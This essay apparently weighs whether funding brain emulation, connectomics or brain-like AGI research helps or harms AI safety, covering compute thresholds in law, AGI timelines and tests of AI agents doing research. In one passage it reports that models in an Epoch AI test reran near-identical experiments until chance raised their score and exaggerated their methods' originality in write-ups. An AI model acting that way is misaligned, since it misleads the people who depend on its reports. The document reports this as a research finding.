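Benson-Tilsen made the argument in much more detail in 2026. He would welcome a true emulation, because an emulated person might improve their own intelligence and then find a way to prevent a catastrophe. But he thinks research towards one does harm by default, because it will probably stop partway.

He starts by observing that science advances gradually. An emulation needs a map of the brain's connections, models of many kinds of cell, and rules for how those cells change over seconds, hours and days. Researchers will master some of these long before others. He considers it very unlikely, though conceivable, that a project would learn nothing about the brain for the first 95 per cent of its life and then learn everything at once.

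Partial brain emulations will come before whole-brain emulations, because anyone who can copy a whole human brain could have copied a small piece of cortex earlier. In Benson-Tilsen's sense, a partial emulation need not think or talk. An accurate long-term simulation of one neuron would count, and he often uses the term to include the tools for making one.

AI developers could then use whatever worked. For example, they might enlarge the cortex of an emulated mouse brain many times and train the result like any other neural network. Training could supply what the emulation lacked, but it would make the system more capable without making it more human, and human values were the reason for wanting an emulation. Emulation researchers might also be tempted to fill gaps with training, since they will probably never be able to record every neuron in a living human brain.

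Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be excellent, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad.

A project could try to avoid this by working in secret until it finished, but he doubts that such a large and long project could prevent leaks. It could also emulate the brain without its slower changes, which he thinks contain the most dangerous algorithms. The emulation might then behave like a person for half a minute, but it couldn't form new concepts or lasting memories. He expects it to be about as useful as an LLM.

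Some supporters of emulation doubt that research on it would help AI developers much. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a discussion in which Anders Sandberg of Oxford University and Randal Koene, who founded the pro-emulation foundation Carboncopies, reached this view. Wiley's explanation is that researchers could reproduce what individual neurons do without understanding the algorithm that the neurons carry out together.

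Byrnes thinks this kind of copying is impractical. He points out that even the fastest computer can't simulate the individual transistors of Pong, a 1972 video game, in real time. Anyone running a brain on a computer will need to simplify it, and can't do that safely without knowing which details matter. If he is right, an emulation project would have to uncover much of the brain's algorithm.

Neuroscience's small contribution to AI so far supports Sandberg and Koene's view. Benson-Tilsen accepts that the contribution has been small, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far yet. He may be right, but then the historical record can't provide much support for his prediction either.

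One reader objected that leaks hardly matter when AI companies are already improving their systems quickly. Benson-Tilsen replied that the plan for using emulations assumes human brains have some decisive ability that AI still lacks. If brains do have it, the research would put that ability on a computer, where AI developers could take it. An emulation might instead be valuable because people trust it, even if it is no cleverer than existing AI, but its advice would be very expensive. Binder estimates that running one would cost $20,000–80,000 an hour.

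### How likely must success be?

A simple calculation shows how the argument depends on the chance of finishing:

expected value = p × B − [p + (1 − p) × q] × H

Here p is the chance that a project produces a true emulation, and B is the benefit if it does. q is the chance that a failed project still gives AI developers a useful partial emulation, and H is the harm from their using it. A successful project also causes this harm, because it produces partial emulations along the way.

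The expected value is zero when

p = q × H / [B − (1 − q) × H]

Suppose a true emulation would raise humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The table shows how likely success must be for the project to do more good than harm.

| Harm from a partial emulation (percentage points) | Chance that a failed project produces one | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.5% |
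| 2 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 14% |

These inputs are invented, but they show that the argument holds even if partial emulations would do much less harm than a true one would do good. With a harm of 2 points and a benefit of 20, a project with a 3 per cent chance of success does more expected harm than good unless it is unlikely to leave anything useful behind. Money that arrives while most of the problems are unsolved mainly buys partial emulations, whereas the same money near the end could pay for the step that produces a true one.

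Benson-Tilsen allows several exceptions. Partial emulations might be harder for AI developers to use than he expects. Emulating only the brain's electrical activity might turn out to be both easy and useful. Flourish or Astera might also find the brain's learning algorithm before anyone has turned it into a dangerous AI. Further emulation research would then reveal little more that could help AI developers, and racing to finish an emulation might be worthwhile.

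That race would be hard to win. Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years of the discovery, and thinks an emulation could take years longer than brain-like AGI even if researchers already had a complete map of someone's neural connections. AGI developers can replace any part of the brain they don't understand with an artificial substitute, but people building a faithful emulation can't do this as freely. The map might also leave out something that the person's memories depend on, such as which genes are active in each neuron.

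### Can a funder pick the safer parts of neuroscience?

Byrnes largely agrees with Benson-Tilsen about organisations that set out to emulate people. If he knew only that someone planned to do emulation research, he would guess, without much confidence, that it was harmful. But he makes an exception for connectomics, which includes some of the projects he is most enthusiastic about.

His reason is that a map of connections records what a brain has learned, much like the weights of a trained network, and only indirectly shows how the brain learned it. The learning method is the dangerous part, and he expects a larger map to add little to what studies of the cortex already show about it.

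Byrnes expects much more from maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain the circuits for innate drives. Most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study how reward signals change what the brain learns. Byrnes hopes to give an AGI something like compassion, so he wants researchers to find out how the brain calculates those signals before they understand the cortex.

Researchers would need centuries to describe all these circuits at their present rate of about ten groups of neurons a year. If a map helped them choose the 100 groups that matter most for social behaviour, they could study those in ten years. They would still have to do the detailed experiments, and they would need a good theory to work out which circuit produces compassion.

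A selective funder could pay to map only these regions in mice. Binder's figures imply that 20 electron microscopes would take about four years to scan a whole mouse brain, so four microscopes could scan a tenth of it in two. A small funder could not afford the human version. Binder estimates that scanning a whole human brain would cost roughly $4 billion, even with faster microscopes that don't yet exist in large numbers. But Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, which weakens the case for mapping mice instead.

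Leaving out the cortex would also answer one of Benson-Tilsen's objections, that an emulation project would want to map the whole cortex. The funder would give up any hope of an emulation but keep most of what Byrnes wants for safety research.

Benson-Tilsen has a more general objection. Many people have claimed to be trading a little extra AI progress for a lot of safety, and he thinks the results have been bad. Grant-makers funded work that was considerably more harmful than they expected. He compares the situation to a used car lot, where there is probably a good deal somewhere, but a buyer who can't tell which car it is should shop elsewhere.

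Byrnes calls this an overreaction. He says it is the same mistake as ignoring every warning of catastrophe because earlier ones were wrong, and that people should examine each argument instead. Benson-Tilsen replies that ignoring such warnings by default is fairly rational, and that the past record should still count heavily even after someone has examined the details.

Funders' influence depends on how well they judge projects. Suppose one in five projects of this kind does more good than harm, and a funder judges each project correctly 70 per cent of the time. Only 37 per cent of the projects it approves will be good. For most of them to be good, the funder would have to be right more than 80 per cent of the time. Byrnes's proposal has an advantage here, because it is much easier for a funder to check which part of the brain a project will map than to predict what a new theory of learning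 might lead to.

The two also disagree about how long there is to prepare. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, so he would rather keep that time than give up some of it for a small chance of progress in alignment. Byrnes thinks the chance of AGI taking that long is somewhat below half. He adds that a basic map of the human brain might not exist until 2040 or 2050, so anyone who wants one has to start early.

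### Do campaigns against LLMs help their replacements?

Byrnes thinks public campaigns to delay AGI concentrate too much on LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that researchers seeking a more powerful successor can present themselves as allies by telling campaigners that they too dislike LLMs and that their own approach will be easier to control.

In his debate with Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes described someone who had worked on a new kind of AI at a university and then joined a training programme for AI safety researchers. Afterwards, this person returned to the same work, on a higher salary, at a nonprofit nominally focused on safety. Byrnes believes this person sincerely wants to make AI safer. He compares such people to environmentalists who oppose nuclear power and end up harming the environment.

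McCaleb's announcement of Astera's AGI programme shows that someone who criticises LLMs can also invest very heavily in replacing them. But safety was only one of his reasons, and he might well have funded the programme even if nobody had campaigned against LLMs.

A campaign can reduce this risk by opposing superintelligence of any kind. Byrnes thinks this outreach is worthwhile, though he expects it to delay AGI only slightly. But a broader message may persuade fewer people, because most people who want restrictions have LLMs in mind.

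### Do computing thresholds miss the brain-like route?

Laws can create a similar bias if they apply only to AI that takes enormous computing power to train. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

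| Training run | Operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI, by Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10²² | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 H100 chips for a month at full speed | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 26% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 200% | 20% |

If Byrnes is right about computing power, a developer could train a brain-like AGI 500 times and still use fewer operations than the European threshold for a single model. Even a developer who needed a thousand chips, as Jacob Cannell expects, could run them for nearly four months before reaching that threshold, and for more than three years before reaching California's.

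The European Commission can still decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk because of what it can do. But its guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, and Byrnes's estimate is only a fifth of that. The Act also largely exempts research on models that aren't yet on the market. Regulators might therefore have no reason to look at a brain-like system until it had become impressive, and Byrnes expects very little time between that point and superintelligence.

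These laws exempt training runs below their computing thresholds, but that probably doesn't lead anyone to switch away from LLMs. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on LLM research won't abandon it to avoid publishing a safety framework. A strict limit on the size of training runs would give developers a much stronger reason to find methods that need less computing. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover Byrnes's system would mean covering training runs that cost about $11,000, and there are far too many of those for a regulator to inspect.

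### Do people and money move when LLMs slow down?

Pressure on LLMs would speed up brain-like AGI only if some of the people or money leaving LLM research moved to the brain-like route. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens, and the available examples are mixed.

Researchers have switched to a rival approach before. When funding for neural networks ran short in the 1960s, the Stanford Research Institute group switched to symbolic AI. Widrow instead moved to work on antennas and telephones, which helped neither approach.

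After more recent setbacks, developers turned to other ways of improving LLMs. Late in 2024, news reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, and companies put more effort into models that reason step by step. American export controls kept the best Nvidia chips from DeepSeek, which responded by training transformers more efficiently. In both cases, another way of improving LLMs was far easier to adopt than a new theory of the cortex.

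Funding for alternatives also doesn't seem to depend on an LLM slowdown. Astera's AGI programme and AMI Labs each received around $1 billion while spending on LLMs was growing extremely fast. Investors may have been looking for the next breakthrough because the last one had made so much money. If so, a collapse in LLM spending could also reduce funding for brain-like AGI.

But the LLM field is so large that moving a tiny share of its funding would matter. Suppose 1 per cent of the world's AI research spending, or about $1.5 billion a year, moved from LLMs to the brain-like route. That would double spending on relevant neuroscience. If brain-like AGI were 15 years away and λ were 0.5, it would arrive about 4.4 years sooner. If LLM-based AGI were ten years away, it would arrive only 18 days later.

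This probably overstates the effect because LLM researchers would be less productive in an unfamiliar field. If they did a tenth as much useful work as the people already there, brain-like AGI would arrive about eight months sooner. That is still a much larger change than any grant considered so far could produce. Someone who wants more time before brain-like AGI should therefore worry about where LLM researchers go next, even if very few of them move. A pause that also covered research into replacements for LLMs would avoid the problem, but it would be much harder to enforce.

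### Can the same act be negligible and harmful?

For most grants, the claim that a small funder can't affect when AGI arrives conflicts with the claim that the same funder might dangerously hasten it, though critics sometimes make both. If Binder's estimate is right that $100 million of neuroscience brings AI forward by about a day, both the harm and the benefit of such funding are limited.

Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Speeding up AI by 0.8 days, Binder's central estimate, would then raise that chance by about 0.002 points, and delaying AI by 0.8 days would lower it by the same amount. Anyone who thinks the delay is too small to matter should think the same of the speedup.

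The grant can still do more harm than good. Binder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk by roughly 0.0003 percentage points, mostly in unlikely cases where a worldwide moratorium gives emulation time to mature. On the assumption about preparation, the harm is about seven times as large as this benefit, though the net harm is tiny. The two would be equal if an extra year of preparation were worth about 0.14 percentage points.

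Benson-Tilsen's argument explains this imbalance. Emulation brings its benefits only if it is finished, but the research may help AI developers a little at every stage. His argument is therefore a better reason to think that most emulation grants have a negative effect than to think that any one of them has a large effect.

People who think everyone's life is at stake may reply that even 0.002 points is a lot, since that would amount to about 180,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone alive. That is a reasonable way to count, but it makes small benefits equally important, so a funder who counts this way can't call a slight delay negligible.

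This test is harder to apply to a grant to search for the brain's missing algorithm, because the grant's average effect combines two very different outcomes. On the earlier assumptions, $100 million would change nothing about 749 times out of 750, but could otherwise advance AI by five years. A critic can say both that the grant will almost certainly have no effect and that it might be disastrous. They are wrong only if they dismiss the benefits because the grant will probably do nothing, but still count the harms from the rare case in which it succeeds.

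The limit doesn't apply to some acts, because their effects have little to do with what they cost. A strict cap on LLM training could redirect more research than any charity could pay for. A donor as rich as McCaleb can create a large part of the brain-like field. Someone who had already found the decisive algorithm could publish it for free. In the earlier illustration, publishing it instead of keeping it secret raised the chance that brain-like AGI comes first by 23 percentage points. Whether that would be a major success or a serious backfire depends on whether one wants brain-like AGI to come first.

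## Does fast progress in LLMs leave time to steer?

A neuroscience programme that needs ten years to produce an algorithm cannot change which kind of AGI comes first if LLM-based AGI arrives in three years. Astera announced its two ten-year commitments in 2025 and 2026, so they run until about 2035 and 2036. Flourish's $500 million would last until about 2031 if the company spent it over five years.

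The deadline also matters for research that helps a little every year. At λ = 0.5, spending $100 million a year on the brain-like route gains about four months over ten years but only 36 days over three.

### When might AGI arrive?

Forecasts range from this month to the middle of the century, partly because people mean different things by AGI. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* reports that Sam Altman has said it could arrive by the end of 2026. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than outperforming them at essentially all intellectual work. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), though AI companies have a commercial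 reason to give early dates.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, said on 13 November 2026 that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

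In a debate two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. His median date for full automation is 2040.

In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published later dates from a panel it surveyed in April and May. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. This milestone is strict, because falling short in a single occupation would delay it. The panel also answered before the year's most surprising results in mathematics.

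The evidence from inside the AI companies is also mixed. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The speed-up is several months ahead of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A simple extrapolation would put fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

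Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. Naam and METR may both be right, since AI can speed up a company's research considerably while people still handle the messier parts.

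Most of these forecasts are about AI in general. Someone who expects AGI in 2047 might think that LLMs will reach it slowly, or that they will stall and something else will replace them. A funder has to separate these possibilities, because 2047 is a date for LLM-based AGI only in the first case.

Byrnes, by contrast, guessed in 2025 that brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, which means between 2030 and 2050. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he wouldn't rule out 2030, because it took only five years to get from the first LLMs to GPT-4, including the time to build huge data centres and train many new experts. But given the state of the research, he doubted that anyone would succeed in under five years. If Patel is right about 2030 and LLMs are the reason, brain-like AGI would have to arrive at the very start of Byrnes's range to come first. If LLMs take until 2050, brain-like AGI would probably come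 first without any help.

### What did 2026 show about LLMs?

Byrnes expects LLMs never to become AGI, so he sees no such deadline. One objection is that if a far better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it already. In 2025, he replied with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A million-dollar prize had not led to a proof, and he wasn't sure that billions would have. He added that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and still have an elegant solution.

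On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis only a few months earlier, after trying more than 600 approaches (Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*).

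Byrnes can no longer use this example to argue that money might not be enough, because industry's billions paid for Claude. But his more general point still holds. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis since 1859, and it was then settled within months, which is how he expects the brain's algorithm to be discovered. He didn't, however, expect an LLM to play the main part in such a discovery.

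He had discussed AI's earlier results in mathematics in comments on his 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. He contrasts LLMs, which in his view mostly absorb what people already know, with AlphaZero, which needed at most 72 hours of training to surpass what humans had learned about chess and Go over centuries. One sign of the difference is that mathematicians can quickly understand an LLM's proof using concepts they already have. A truly new body of knowledge would take them years to learn, as advanced number theory does for a teenager.

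The Riemann proof is a good test of this distinction, and the early evidence is mixed. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that the argument derives from a known method and that he steered Claude towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting. That sounds like a modest step beyond existing knowledge. But he also says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that the proof contains much more mathematics than he had expected. He expects others to simplify it enormously. Byrnes's account will look better if the proof shrinks to a few pages in familiar terms than if specialists need years to absorb it.

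Byrnes still thinks there is a kind of "figuring things out" that LLMs will never be able to do, but admits he finds it hard to turn this into predictions. He is confident that LLMs will not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but that prediction won't help a funder who has to decide by 2028 whether LLMs are about to stall.

His *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, written in February, gives a more measurable reason to think they might. Apart from the transformer itself, he credits better learning algorithms with only about a tenfold gain in training efficiency since 2018. He tests this against the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell 600-fold in seven years. His rough breakdown is

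6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

If most of the progress comes from chips and data, it could slow when companies can't get much more of either. But Byrnes wasn't trying to forecast LLMs, and matching a 2019 model cheaply is a different task from building a model better than today's best. The tenfold figure also leaves out reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which has probably contributed a lot to recent gains. METR's finding that extra computing doesn't explain Anthropic's speed-up makes an early slowdown less likely.

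Mathematics and coding are unusual because a computer can check the answers. Understanding AI points out that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Byrnes's test, building a large company without human help, is much more like planning a wedding. The year's results should make people more confident that LLMs can reach AGI, but they are weaker evidence about long projects where nobody can tell along the way whether the work is right.

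### Would a new approach take long?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI could be close even if LLMs can't reach it. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. One way to write it is

chance that the next breakthrough takes more than t years = a / (a + t)

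where a is the number of years since the last breakthrough of that size: 9 for the transformer and 16 for modern deep learning.

| Next breakthrough as important as | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Brain-like AGI would branch off before the transformer, so deep learning is the better comparison. Using it gives a median of 2042, close to the middle of Byrnes's range. But the formula gives only a 37 per cent chance that the wait will be between 5 and 25 years, because it allows for much longer delays than he does.

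Lindy's law is a crude guide because it uses a single interval and predicts a breakthrough of a certain size, which may not be the breakthrough that brain-like AGI requires. Alexander thinks its predictions are too slow because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI is beginning to help them.

More importantly for steering, he also argues that the leading companies have no reason to risk their money on something else while LLMs keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he argues, they will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, then give the best one all their computing power. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies have now done.

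If Alexander is right, a small funder could still matter by ensuring that a brain-like algorithm is among those proposals. A working toy model might suddenly attract more money than Astera has promised for a decade. But the companies would choose among the proposals and would probably favour whatever they could attach to their existing models. Greenblatt expects this too, arguing in his comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that early versions of a brain-like algorithm would work better if developers added far more imitation than any brain uses. The result would be a hybrid, and the funder might have improved LLMs instead of replacing them.

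In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's readers disagreed about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. One used Byrnes's argument that later training can't turn an imitator into a continual learner, so a system has to learn that way from the start. Another thought companies have little reason to build it yet, because they replace their models every few months and a customer's copy that had learned on the job would have to start again with each upgrade. If the second reader is right, companies could add continual learning to LLMs soon after progress slows, and the brain-like route would lose one of its main advantages.

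### Could LLMs find it themselves?

LLMs might also discover the next approach before any person does. The companies with the most AI agents and chips would then largely decide when brain-like AGI arrives, and a funder of human researchers could contribute little.

Byrnes expects LLMs to be useful tools in this search, like Google or a programming library, but not independent researchers. They are already unusually valuable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes asking the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. However, coding agents could be that valuable to researchers without producing any good ideas of their own.

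*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. It then compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

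On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated how original the methods were.

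Newer models did better, probably because their training data covered SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but no model fully matched the original result. This suggests that agents have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out.

They did no better on open-ended questions. Researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 for each. The papers' human authors rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they were poor at deciding which ideas to give more computing power and when to abandon one, and neither attempt used half of its budget.

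Spending more on agents doesn't yet solve this problem. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which it makes more progress per dollar than people do. In tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, agents spent more than $10,000 on some attempts but had horizons of only $0–3,000. People need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1 per cent faster, so an agent with a $3,000 horizon is better value than people only for gains of up to about 1.2 per cent.

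The contest resembles part of LLM research fairly well, but it rewards many small improvements. Finding a new learning algorithm may instead depend on one large idea, and the agents have had even less success with that kind of work. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran newer models on a version of the contest for days. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

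AI agents can beat people when each test is short and has a clear score. In an Anthropic study published in August, agents developed training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, and each attempt took only about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents' best methods overtook experienced researchers' proposals within six hours on average, The Indian Express reports. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

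This creates a difficulty for Byrnes. If researchers can find the brain's algorithm by trying out ideas on toy models, each test will be quick and need little compute, and agents do well at that kind of work. But the search has no clear score, because nobody knows how to tell from a toy model's performance whether it would lead to AGI. Agents will probably help much more once someone devises a good test, and paying for one might be among the more useful things a small funder could do for this route. The largest companies could then run that test with far more agents than a small funder could.

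The results from autumn 2026 may soon be out of date. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast. A plan that relies on LLMs staying bad at invention for another ten years is therefore risky.

### How much does the gap change a funder's chances?

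A funder can use these forecasts to calculate how much its spending would raise the chance that brain-like AGI comes first. Suppose it spends $100 million a year on the brain-like route from the start of 2027, on top of $1.5 billion from everyone else, and λ is 0.5. Suppose also that brain-like AGI would otherwise arrive in 2040 on average, and that the standard deviation of the arrival gap is eight years. The earlier formula then gives the increase, but only money spent before LLM-based AGI arrives can affect which comes first.

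| LLM-based AGI expected | Expected gap | Money spent by then | Time gained by then | Rise in the chance that brain-like AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 years | $300 million | 36 days | 0.2 percentage points |
| 2035 | 5 years | $800 million | 3 months | 1.1 points |
| 2040 | 0 years | $1.3 billion | 5 months | 2.1 points |
| 2050 | −10 years | $2.3 billion | 9 months | 1.7 points |

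Someone who agrees with Patel should expect about a tenth as much influence as someone who shares Erdil's median date, if both think LLMs will produce the AGI in question. Much of the difference arises because Erdil's date leaves ten more years to spend money. Each dollar has a little less than half as much influence when one type of AGI is expected ten years before the other as when both are expected at the same time.

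Greater confidence again reduces the influence. With a standard deviation of three years instead of eight, the 0.2 points for 2030 fall to about 0.005. The table also assumes that every year of research brings brain-like AGI a little closer, which isn't true of a programme that produces nothing useful until its last year.

Whether faster research reduces a small funder's influence depends on which routes speed up. In the second row, LLM-based AGI is expected in 2035. If AI agents double the speed of only LLM research, that date moves to 2031, the expected gap grows to nine years, and the rise falls from 1.1 points to about 0.3. If agents double the speed of both routes, brain-like AGI is expected in mid-2033, the original gap and its standard deviation both halve, and the rise stays at 1.1 points for half the money.

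Whether LLM agents speed up the brain-like route depends on what that route still needs. Agents can already write code and run experiments on toy models, so they could speed up a search for algorithms that requires nothing else. They can do little to shorten the months that living neurons take to mature. A funder who expects LLM-based AGI soon therefore has more reason to pay for work on algorithms than for new brain recordings.
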